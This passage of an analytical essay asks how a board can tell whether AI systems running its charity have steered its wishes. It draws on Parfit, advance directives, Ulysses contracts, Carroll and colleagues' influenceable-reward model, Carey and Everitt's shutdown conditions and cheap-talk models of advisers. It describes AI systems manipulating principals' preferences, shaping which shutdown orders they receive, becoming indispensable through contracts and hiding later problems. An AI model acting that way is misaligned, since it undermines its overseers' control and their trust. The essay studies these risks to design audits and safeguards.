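Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. This doesn't apply to a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, because addiction clouds his judgment, but it does apply to the Russian, whose judgment is clear. Parfit suggests that the wife might still feel bound. On his view, being the same person over time consists of connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. She may therefore regard her middle-aged husband as a later self of the man she married, and believe that only the young man, who no longer exists, could release her.

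In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses this reasoning against Parfit, who also holds that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. If the middle-aged man is a new self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife has probably changed too, so her promise may no longer bind her. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her.

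The same dilemma applies to the charity's first wish. If the board in year three is the same principal as the first board, it can withdraw its earlier instruction, and if it is a different principal, the first board had no right to decide for it. Parfit's description hardly fits the board anyway, since a member who has moved from 40 million to 80 million keeps nearly all her memories and most of her convictions.

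Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies to Parfit that people can change drastically and remain themselves if they made the change, but not if wholly external forces imposed it. She also compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way of making decisions together. A board is an agent of this kind. By her standard, a board that reached 80 million through its own debate changed itself. A board whose options, facts and minutes all came from the organization is harder to classify, because its members did think about what they read. Korsgaard accepts that it can be hard to tell when people have changed themselves.

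### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families face a similar conflict when a patient has written an advance directive, which gives instructions for her care in case she later can't make medical decisions. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) recounts the best-known example, from Ronald Dworkin's book *Life's Dominion*. Margo has serious and permanent dementia. Years earlier, while fully competent, she signed a directive about what should happen if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Suppose she asked doctors not to prolong her life, but she now enjoys music and gardening and shows no wish to die.

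Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which are met when what a person cares about becomes a reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cares about his wooden boat, which other people can preserve for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks doctors can likewise serve Margo's critical interest in avoiding a life she considered undignified, even though she no longer understands that interest.

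Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, puts the patient's present interests first. In 1986 she argued that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so past interests are no longer relevant. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death when the patient can still enjoy life. She also doubts that healthy people know enough to write good directives, partly because they are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like.

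Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a position between the two. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to run her own life and still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thinks that her present values should then guide her care, and that whoever makes decisions for her should help to carry them out. (Jaworska also wrote the encyclopedia article, so she was a party to the dispute it describes.)

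Dworkin gives the earlier self authority only when the later one has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether. Being unable to follow one complicated medical decision isn't enough. Unlike Margo, a competent board that has changed its mind can explain its priorities, weigh costs and act on its conclusions, so its present wish prevails even by Dworkin's test.

Dworkin's argument also relies on the earlier Margo having been more capable than the later one, but a board probably knows more after two years of running clinics than it did when it chose 40 million. And an advance directive concerns the patient's own life, whereas the board spends money it holds for its clinics' patients. Honouring a board member's old ideal for her sake would therefore be a poor reason to build more or fewer clinics.

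In one respect, the case for looking back at the earlier wish is stronger for the charity's board than for Margo. A disease changed Margo, and nobody arranged it to get a decision out of her. The charity's organization helped change its board's preferences and received a larger budget as a result. That is a good reason to investigate the change, but not to treat the board as incompetent.

### Consenting in advance to compulsory treatment

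Psychiatry offers a closer parallel to the board's case, because a patient in a crisis can often still argue and refuse. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a patient who is well agrees to compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis. She and a member of her treatment team both sign it. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, she can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

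*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, with an update in 2020. Some other jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have similar provisions. German law makes advance directives binding in mental health care but has no explicit rules for self-binding ones. The main worry is that the directives are meant to bring treatment early, before a patient loses her savings or her job, when she may still be competent to refuse it.

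*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought it a good idea for people to be able to insist that others respect their care plan even if they disagreed with it when ill, 13% were neutral and 10% were against. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. Among 65 opponents, 40% said their thinking when unwell was valid, and about half had practical concerns about writing or using the directives.

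Support may be lower among patients in general than in the survey. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, counting carers. They also read at the start of the question that some people think such statements are a good idea. But many respondents knew what they were agreeing to, since about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law.

The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show whether self-binding directives help patients. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes two milder documents: a standard psychiatric advance directive, which a patient can write and sign alone, and a joint crisis plan, which she and her treatment team sign. Experience with these would be weak evidence about self-binding directives, because neither lets her consent in advance to compulsory treatment or bars her from revoking the document in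 a crisis.

People with bipolar disorder have often been ill and recovered several times, so they can compare the two states before they write a directive, and they can revise it after each episode. The charity's board has moved to 80 million once and has not moved back, so it has no such experience.

### Which self should outsiders help?

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considers people who seem to have two selves that take turns in command. For example, one self sets the alarm clock and the other refuses to get up. In another example, from the film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, although Ahab understands what is happening and begs them not to.

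Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because Ahab would be grateful later. Then he began to doubt that gratitude proves anything. He wasn't the one about to be burned, so he was taking the side of the Ahab who wanted to live. He makes the same point about the alarm clock. He writes only when he is awake, so nobody represents the self who would rather stay in bed. Both selves may be authentic, in which case outsiders have to treat two parties fairly and can't settle the matter by identifying the real one.

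When someone asks his friends to stop him from driving home drunk, they usually do what he asked while sober, and he will be sober again in the morning, when they can explain why. A board that comes to want to spend 80 million may want to do so every year from then on. In that case the board would not return to its earlier preference, so by holding spending at 40 million the auditor would be choosing the earlier board's wishes over the later board's, not restoring the earlier board.

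Jon Elster once proposed that the authentic self is usually the one that plans ahead to restrain the other. But the influenced board can plan ahead too. It might sign ten-year building contracts so that no later board could return to 40 million. Schelling, imagining a law that enforced vows, warns that the "wrong self" might bind the other first.

English-speaking legal systems mostly refuse to enforce promises that people make to themselves. Schelling points out that an American can't legally bind a weight-loss camp to keep him there after he asks to leave. A vow also lacks a natural enforcer, because nobody else loses anything when someone skips his morning push-ups. Schelling recommends cautious experiments rather than full enforcement or giving up on the idea. He notes that the law guards against rash decisions mainly by making people wait, for example by requiring two readings of a bill.

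### The case for present authority

If principals could never change their earlier wishes, they couldn't act on what they learned. The first board set its figure before it had opened any clinics under the plan. It may have underestimated how many patients would come, or chosen 40 million because someone happened to mention that number. An early wish predates the organization's later influence, but it can still reflect ignorance, habit or other people's influence.

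Circumstances can also change after someone makes a commitment. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a penalty whenever he smokes, then learns that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke. The better he designed the commitment, the harder it is to escape. A charity with a firm ceiling of 40 million would have the same problem if an epidemic broke out or a neighbouring health service collapsed.

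The first board will never have considered many of the new questions. Suppose it wanted 20 clinics, and the organization now proposes 60 vans that carry nurses from village to village. Somebody has to decide whether a van counts as a clinic. If the organization decides, it controls the standard by which others judge it. If an outsider decides, that person gains power over the charity without being responsible for its patients, whereas the present board at least has to answer for the results.

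A further objection applies when the principal is a group. Elster had compared collective commitments, such as constitutions, to Ulysses tying himself to the mast. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) because he had come to think that people in politics more often try to bind others than themselves. If a board of nine votes five to four for a permanent ceiling, the majority binds the four colleagues who opposed it and future members who had no vote. The majority may want to win the argument for good rather than protect everyone from a later weakness.

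A strict rule in favour of early wishes would also give the organization a reason to keep its board from learning. A charity praised for staying near 40 million might stop telling its board about villages that need clinics. The next section discusses a formal result showing that optimizing initial preferences can lock them in.

Together these arguments refute the claim that an early wish should bind a competent board, but the wish can still serve as evidence. The present board can keep final authority and still be required to consider what it once wanted, and why, before using that authority.

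### Three ways to reach 80 million

Suppose the first board wanted 40 million in order to build clinics at 2 million each, and the board now wants 80 million.

In one version, independent builders confirm that the cost of a clinic has halved to 1 million. Whether cheaper clinics justify a larger budget depends on why the board chose 40 million.

| Reason the board recorded for 40 million | Clinics it supports at the new price | Budget, in millions |
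|---|---|---|
| The region needs 20 clinics | 20 | 20 |
| The charity can safely spend 40 million | 40 | 40 |
| Build wherever a clinic would treat at least 5,000 patients a year for each million spent | 80 | 80 |

The last row assumes that 20 sites would have at least 10,000 patients a year, enough to justify a clinic at the old price, and that 80 sites would have at least 5,000. If the board recorded this reason, the move to 80 million follows from its original priorities and the new price, and the auditor has no drift to report. If it recorded either of the other reasons, lower costs don't explain the increase, and the auditor should ask what else has changed.

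In another version, a clinic still costs 2 million, the same number of villages lack one, and nurses are as scarce as before, so the board has changed its priorities, or at least how it weighs them. The change may be legitimate, since members can decide that they used to care too little about remote villages. But the auditor can show members the reasons in their early statement, away from any briefing by the organization, and ask which ones they now reject. If the board still wants 80 million after that, the charity should spend 80 million. The auditor should record that the wish has changed without new facts, and that nobody has ruled out the organization's influence as the cause.

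The hardest case is one where the organization is the only source for the claim that costs have halved. The board's reasoning may be sound, because 80 million would follow from its original priorities if the claim were true. The early statement can't establish whether the claim is true, but it does show that the extra 40 million depends on one fact, which is much easier to check than a whole plan.

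The board could get quotes from builders of its own choosing. If it can't, it could release the first 40 million and wait. That money would pay for 40 clinics at the new price but only 20 at the old one, and members can count finished buildings without the organization's help. They should also count the nurses inside, since the organization could halve the price by leaving things out. If the claim is true, waiting means some villages will get their clinics a year late.

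### Writing a usable early statement

The figure of 40 million alone would have helped little in any of these cases. The first board should therefore also record its reasons and the tradeoffs it would accept. It might write that it wants about 20 clinics, that it won't open one without enough nurses to run it, and that it would rather treat fewer patients well than leave new buildings half staffed. If members disagreed, the statement should give each view and how many members held it, so that nobody can later describe a narrow vote as a settled view.

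The board should also list conditions for revising the statement. It could agree to reconsider if building costs changed by 25 percent, if a large donor appeared or withdrew, or if a year passed without a review. The organization shouldn't be the only judge of whether a condition has been met. Because nobody can foresee every emergency, the board also needs a general way to depart from the statement, such as two votes three months apart, with a faster route when lives are at risk.

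The right time for a board to write down its wishes is before it begins to depend on the organization, which may be well before AI systems run most of the charity. Dependence begins when members can no longer get figures, drafts or a second opinion from anyone else. If they write too early, however, they know little about the situation they are planning for, which is the weakness Dresser sees in dementia directives. Members could reduce this problem by first spending a few weeks in existing clinics and hearing from people who disagree about expansion. A board that already depends on its organization can look for evidence of its earlier wishes in old minutes, letters and members' own notes. A new statement would record its present wishes, including any influence the organization has already had on them.

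Finally, the board should name an outside interpreter, such as a retired health official, and a successor. The interpreter would judge whether a new proposal fits the recorded reasons and explain the answer in writing. Parfit's Russian gave his wife a veto, but an interpreter with a veto would become a principal nobody had chosen. The interpreter should instead have the right to be heard and to delay an increase for up to three months, which is enough to make the board look at its earlier reasons. The delay should never apply to an order to stop or cut back. If the board wants 20 million next year, the organization should cut to 20 million at once, even though the early statement said 40.

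## Can the baseline be what principals would want without the organization's influence?

An early wish doesn't reflect anything the board has learned since. An auditor could instead try to work out what the board would want today if it had lived through the same two years without the organization's influence. That wish could still reflect building costs and nursing shortages, but the organization couldn't change it by steering the board.

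*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an AI system whose actions can change what the person it serves wants. It uses the model to compare eight standards for judging such a system, one of which is what the person would want without the system's influence.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the model, the world at step *t* is in a state *s*ₜ and the person is in a cognitive state *θ*ₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action *a*ₜ, which can change both, and *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) gives the probability of each possible next pair of states. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ for scoring the system's actions, so the same person may score the same action differently after their cognitive state changes.

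A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The charity's board is in such a situation, because the best plan for a board that wants to spend 40 million isn't the best for a board that wants to spend 80 million.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob assigns −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and +10 to being left alone. Once influenced, he assigns +100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone. Suppose Bob starts in his ordinary state and the system maximizes his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment.

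| Number of steps | Total if the system always shows them | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately. It loses 100 points at the first step but gains 100 at each later step, because Bob is then glad that he was changed.

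If ordinary Bob really dreads this future, his first score should arguably be lower than −100. For inaction to be the better policy over ten steps, it would have to be below −800. But if ordinary Bob may choose his score to get the result he wants, so may influenced Bob, and each can keep choosing a more extreme score to outweigh the other's. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

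Carroll and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond these particular numbers, for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. In these cases, if the person's average satisfaction is eventually higher after the influence than it could be without it, a system that maximizes felt satisfaction over a long enough period will always influence them.

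Making the system plan over a shorter period helps only sometimes. It removes slow kinds of influence, but a website optimized only for the next click is rewarded for misleading headlines, because the loss of trust comes later. YouTube experimented with longer planning periods partly to avoid such clickbait. If the charity's engineers tuned its papers only for the next vote, the systems would have no incentive to influence the board over several years, but more incentive to hide problems that will appear after the vote.

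### Eight standards

The table shows how each of the eight standards scores a system's actions, what it recommends for Bob over ten steps if he starts in his ordinary state, and how it can fail. Carroll and colleagues devised the constrained standard and the "no version worse off" standard themselves.

| Standard | Wishes it uses | Recommendation for Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's wishes at each moment | Influence him | Rewards creating wishes that are easier to satisfy |
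| Final | The person's wishes at the end | Influence him | Accepts any influence that the person ends up approving |
| Initial | The person's wishes at the start | Do nothing | Locks those wishes in, and can leave the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts | The wishes the person would have had at each moment if the system had done nothing | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on those wishes |
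| Constrained real-time | The person's wishes at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Do nothing | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's wishes now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set of wishes that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Needs a justification for the choice |
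| No version worse off | All the wishes the person could come to have | Do nothing | A single objecting version can block an action |

Under the initial standard, the system's behavior depends heavily on when designers record a person's wishes. If they first survey Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will draw him back in. Surveying him again wouldn't necessarily help, because a Bob who is still a conspiracy theorist will ask for more. This lock-in can also stop people from discovering new interests. In an example based on a cooking game, a player who cares only about serving finished dishes would come to enjoy preparing onions if he tried it. A robot helper that serves his initial wishes therefore blocks him from picking up an onion, even when the team would score more points if he did.

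The initial standard doesn't even guarantee that the person's wishes stay the same. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him, and he becomes a poet and finds he hates it. The system keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his initial wishes.

The final standard places no limit on the system's influence over Bob. Even over a single step, the system scores higher by showing him conspiracy theories, because once influenced he rates that choice at +100 in hindsight, whereas if left alone he rates inaction at only +10. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery or hiding information. Judging the charity by its board's approval after two years of briefings creates the same incentive.

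The "no version worse off" standard allows a policy only if every version of the person does at least as well under it as under inaction. In symbols, *EU*_θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*_θ(*π*₀) for every *θ*, where *EU*_θ is that version's expected total reward and *π*₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. Suppose the charity spends 10 million if the organization does nothing, and the board could come to want any figure from 20 to 80 million. A board that wants 20 million prefers 10 million to anything above 30 million, so the organization may spend at most 30 million. If the board could also come to want exactly 10 million, the organization may not raise spending at all. The standard therefore allows an organization to do less when it can more easily change its board's wishes, because more versions of the board can object.

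No formula for choosing among these standards will work everywhere. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand but is glad of it once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the website to leave Bob alone. The charity's auditor faces the same problem.

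### What would doing nothing mean?

The natural shifts standard formalizes the counterfactual baseline. It uses a definition of influence that compares two probability distributions over the whole path of a person's reward functions, one with the system acting and one with it doing nothing. The system has influenced the person if the two distributions differ.

This works for Bob because the system can leave him alone. But many systems have to do something. A news website has to show its readers some page, so Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example. They reason that a site ranking stories by readers' votes would show ordinary news by default, but they call this choice of baseline somewhat arbitrary. They advise particular caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define.

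The charity is an extreme case, because the organization writes everything its board reads. If "doing nothing" means sending the board no papers, the board would probably still want 40 million, since nobody would have told it about the nursing shortage. An honest organization that reported the shortage would then seem to have drifted, just as it does when judged by what the board first wanted.

Inaction might instead mean giving the board the papers that the charity's former human staff would have written. But those staff had their own aims and may have steered the board too, and now that they have left, nobody can know what they would have written about this year's costs. Sending the board raw records wouldn't be neutral either. Its nine members can't read 4,000 pages of payroll and site surveys, so whoever puts the pages in order largely decides what they notice. The auditor also couldn't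 define inaction as repeating last year's papers, because that would treat all the influence up to last year as natural.

So the auditor can only estimate what the board would want under different influence, not under none. The board should therefore decide in advance what to compare its briefings with, such as papers that a competent human staff would write from the same records. Even a perfect estimate would be a poor instruction for the organization to follow. Without encouragement, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so a system that serves that wish still pushes him into a life he hates.

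### A comparison group

To estimate the chosen counterfactual, the auditor could set up comparison boards with members similar to the charity's and have other people brief them for two years. Suppose ten such boards start at 40 million and end at an average of 55 million, while the charity's board ends at 77.5 million. The comparison boards' average rise of 15 million would suggest how far events alone might have moved the charity's board. The other 22.5 million is an estimate of the extra effect of the organization's briefings.

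The comparison boards need to live through the same two years because people's wishes also change for reasons unrelated to any adviser. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists several, including cultural drift, generational change and abrupt changes in people's circumstances. If an epidemic makes the whole country want to spend more on clinics, the comparison boards probably will too, and the auditor won't blame the organization for that part of the change.

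However, an estimate for one board is very uncertain. If boards with the same kind of briefing typically end up 15 million above or below their average, the standard error of the 22.5 million estimate is about 16 million. More comparison boards would hardly reduce it, because the charity has only one board of its own. An AI vendor could get a much more precise estimate by randomly assigning 40 charities to two groups, with its systems briefing 20 boards and outsiders briefing the other 20. The standard error would then be about 5 million.

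The comparison boards would also need facts about the clinics. If these came from the organization, its omissions would affect both sides of the comparison, and the estimated effect of its influence would be too small. Members who knew they were spending imaginary money might also choose more boldly than a real board. Boards briefed by accountants might choose 35 million, while boards briefed by village doctors might choose 65 million. An auditor who used both groups would get a range of estimates, and would still have to judge whether the organization's papers were more misleading than the briefers' or better.

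### Removing the incentive to steer

Engineers could also try to remove the organization's reason for steering its principals' preferences, which wouldn't require measuring how far it has steered them. A system with a path-specific objective chooses its actions as if one causal route from them to its reward didn't exist. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a version called causal indifference, meant for systems that people may need to shut down. Such a system looks for the plan that does best across two imagined cases, one where people tell it to continue and one where they tell it to stop. It ignores its effect on which order they give, so it prepares for both and gains nothing by making either more likely.

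The charity's engineers could likewise score a draft paper on how well the clinics would work both if the board approved the plan and if it refused, but never on whether the board approves. This would remove the pressure that comes from tuning papers to pass without queries. But as Carey and Everitt point out, causal indifference gives a system no incentive to inform people properly, and papers that nobody designed to persuade can still persuade. Carroll and colleagues add that such methods assume accidental influence is milder than deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues, who formalized this assumption in 2022, found that it appeared to fail in their simulation of a recommender system.

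### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set three conditions for keeping a system under human control:

- Obedience means that the system certainly shuts down if a person orders it to. In symbols, *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is the order, *S* = 0 is the shutdown, and "do" means that the order is given, whatever led to it.
- Vigilance means that the person gives the order whenever stopping would be better for them than continuing, judged from the information they have and from what the system actually does.
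- Caution means that people can expect to end up no worse off than a neutral level if the system shuts down.

They prove that a system meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the person.

Obedience alone isn't control, because a system can influence which orders it receives. For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might switch off whenever a user asked, but shape the conversation so that the user never asked. The charity that spends whatever its board approves can likewise influence what the board decides to approve.

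Even an obedient system with a vigilant user can make itself indispensable. Suppose the organization has signed contracts that would cost the charity 30 million to cancel, while finishing the unwanted clinics would waste 20 million. A vigilant board lets the work continue, though it would have been better off if the organization had never signed. The caution condition rules out a system making itself indispensable in this way.

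Carey and Everitt also consider a system that manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down exactly when it should, but it fails the user if they come to care simply about being obeyed. A charity that overrides its board based on a theory of what the board would want without its influence would fail in the same way.

These conditions still allow a good deal of manipulation. The vigilance condition concerns only the order to shut down, so a system may influence people's moods, preferences or other instructions as long as continuing is still better than stopping. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Suppose the charity's systems improve care by an amount worth 50 million, but do 20 million of harm by steering the board towards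 a larger expansion. A vigilant board keeps the systems running because it gains 30 million overall, and the steering continues.

Vigilance and caution are also hard to verify, because both depend on what is truly good for the person. If designers knew that, they could build a system to pursue it directly and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and training that favours actions with small or reversible effects. The charity's auditor could at least check whether the charity can afford to get out of each building contract.

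### Limits on how wishes may change

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people can't state wishes in their model about how their own wishes should change. Kanwal and Tran make such wishes the centre of Constructive Alignment. They think that influence is unavoidable and often good, so they set limits on how a system may change people and don't specify which preferences people should end up with. They also criticize the "no version worse off" standard, because inaction always passes it and it would probably recommend inaction in most real cases. They propose five limits:

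- Inner coherence means that conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a set level.
- Reflective endorsement means that the person's regret at the end stays below a set level.
- Bounded influence means that the person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under a reference policy.
- Epistemic integrity means that, on average, factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow.
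- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it protects their future options.

Bounded influence uses the counterfactual baseline again, but the reference policy doesn't have to be inaction. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest it could be a human tutor. At each step, they measure the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the reference policy. They limit both the largest distance and their sum over all steps. The table applies this to the charity with two possible references.

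| Time | Board wants, in millions | Reference that stays at 40 | Distance | Reference that learns | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 months | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 12 months | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 18 months | 75 | 40 | 35 | 65 | 10 |
| 24 months | 77.5 | 40 | 37.5 | 70 | 7.5 |
| Sum | | | 122.5 | | 37.5 |

With a total limit of 50, the organization fails against the first reference and passes against the second. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on which reference and limit someone chooses.

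Using expected preferences can also miss some influence. If an agreeable system were equally likely to push a cautious board to zero and a bold one to 80 million, the average would still be 40 million and the measure would show no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the whole range of possible paths.

A survey could easily measure reflective endorsement, but the charity's board would pass because it is happy with 80 million. The systems could improve the board's inner coherence by persuading members to stop caring about quality, since they would then feel no conflict about opening clinics without nurses. The other limits would have to prevent this. Empowerment is more practical to check, because an auditor can calculate how much of next year's budget the organization has already committed and how much the board can still change.

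Kanwal and Tran say that they haven't fixed the distance measure, the tolerances or the reference policy, and that their five limits aren't the only reasonable ones. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. In such cases, a system may have to change people's preferences to protect their ability to choose.

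*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* treats rewarding an AI system for acting against users' true preferences as a failure of alignment. True preferences would give auditors a fixed standard, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find out what they are. Researchers would need either a perfect account of how people's mistakes distort their answers or a person who made no such mistakes. For some settings, *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests a more modest standard based on choices people made after deliberating over all the information they had. But the charity's board could deliberate carefully over the papers it was given and still miss whatever they left out.

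Of the five limits, epistemic integrity is the easiest to test against outside facts. Before and after each briefing, members could write down the chance that a new clinic will open with enough nurses. The auditor could then grade each forecast by its Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. If a member moves from 60% to 90% and the clinic opens without enough nurses, her error rises from 0.36 to 0.81. One forecast proves little, but a rise across dozens would suggest that the briefings were misleading the board. An organization could still pass by leaving existing errors alone, since the limit only requires that errors don't grow. The auditor should also ask members about subjects that the papers never mention.

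## Can independent advice give principals views the organization does not control?

The board can't remove the organization's influence, but it can add an independent channel, which is a source of advice or information whose content, staffing and access to the principal the organization doesn't control. In the first clinic example, an observer could learn almost nothing from one approval about whether the organization was faithful, because an unfaithful organization that shaped the board's papers won approval 90 times in 100 and a faithful one 95. If outside advice cut the unfaithful organization's approvals to 50 in 100 and left the faithful one's at 95, one approval would raise the chance of faithfulness from 50% to 66%.

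To give principals views the organization doesn't control, advisers need their own sources of information, so that they can find out what the organization leaves out. Someone other than the organization has to hire them and be able to dismiss them. They shouldn't gain by agreeing or disagreeing with the organization. They also need to be able to reach the board directly, without waiting for an invitation.

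A second opinion based on the organization's own data doesn't give principals a separate source of information. Suppose the board hires consultants to review the plan for 80 million, using a staffing file that leaves out the empty nursing posts. They check the arithmetic honestly and agree with the plan. Nine more firms using the same file would also agree, and the board would still know nothing about the vacancies. An outsider could do far better by picking ten nursing posts at random and checking whether anyone filled them. If a third of the posts were empty, the chance of missing every vacancy would be under 2%.

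### Setting two biased advisers against each other

Anyone who knows enough about clinics to advise on them probably has a stake in them. Whether a second biased adviser helps depends on the direction of each adviser's bias.

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, extend the cheap talk model to two advisers who both know the right budget, which for the charity lies between 0 and 100 million. The advisers speak in turn and in public, and the board knows how biased each one is. The table converts one of their examples to the charity's scale. One adviser wants 2.5 million more than the right budget, and the other wants 11 million more.

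| Whom the board consults | Board's typical error, in millions |
|---|---|
| Only the adviser biased by 2.5 million | 9.1 |
| Only the adviser biased by 11 million | 18.2 |
| Both, when each knows about the other | 15.7 |
| Both, when neither knows about the other | 9.0 |

The third row shows the best outcome in which both advisers' messages matter, and it is worse than ignoring the more biased adviser. Krishna and Morgan prove that adding a second adviser who is biased in the same direction, and at least as strongly, never improves on consulting the first alone. If the charity's planners and its building contractor both want expansion, the board gains nothing by hearing both unless it can keep them from knowing about each other.

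Advisers with opposing biases can reveal much more. Suppose the organization wants to spend 5 million more than the right figure, and a cautious health official wants to spend less than the right figure. The official proposes a figure first. The organization can accept it or object, but the board listens to an objection only if the organization asks for at least 10 million more than the official proposed.

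Suppose the right figure is 50 million. If the official says 50, the organization gains nothing by objecting, because it wants 55 and the 60 it would get is as far from 55 as 50 is. If the official says 45, the organization objects and gets 55. Understating the need therefore raises spending from 50 to 55, so the official does better to tell the truth. The board learns the exact figure whenever the right figure is below 90 million. Its typical error is 0.9 million, compared with 12.6 million when it asks only the organization.

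The method stops working near the top of the range, where a large enough objection would exceed any budget the board could justify. It also fails if both advisers are extremists (here, biased by 50 million or more), because neither then reveals anything. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2001) add that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the full truth. All this assumes that the board knows the advisers' biases and that both advisers know the facts. A health official who has seen only the organization's papers can't correct them.

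### Dividing the questions between advisers

*Multiple referrals and multidimensional cheap talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that a board deciding several issues can, in theory, usually learn everything two advisers know, however biased they are. In the simplest case, the organization wants too much expansion but has no stake in nurses' pay, and a nurses' union wants higher pay but has no stake in expansion. The board follows the union on expansion and the organization on pay. Each adviser then influences only the issue on which it agrees with the board, so neither has a reason to lie.

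A fixed budget can make it impossible to keep two biased advisers honest. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) describe a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other favours the military. She wants to follow each adviser on the item the other favours, but the two figures could exceed the budget. She would then know that someone had lied, but not who. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no response to such contradictions keeps both advisers honest.

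People also find it hard to combine advice across issues. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested this with two issues and 129,600 equally likely answers. When each adviser was unbiased on one issue, just under a quarter of decision makers' choices were exactly right, and many more were close. When both advisers were biased on both issues, decision makers could still in theory work out the correct answer, but they treated the issues separately and missed what they could learn about one from the other. A board should therefore look for an adviser with no stake in the answer to each question, rather than expect its members to work out the truth from advisers who are biased on all of them.

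### When rivals tell the board less

Competition can also reduce information when advisers choose what to investigate. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. Their 2011 working paper gives the example of two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy a drug only if its chance of working well exceeds 50%.

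If neither company helps customers find out, each sells to 25% of them. If both help, each sells to 34%. But a company that helps alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%. So neither helps, although the two companies would have told customers everything if they had colluded.

The result changes if each company can test the other's drug, because each then gains by exposing its rival's failures. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that if each adviser alone can supply as much information as all of them together, competition can't leave people less informed than collusion would. A board that invites a rival planner should therefore let that planner inspect the organization's sites and payroll. If each planner can describe only its own proposal, the board may learn less than it would if they worked together.

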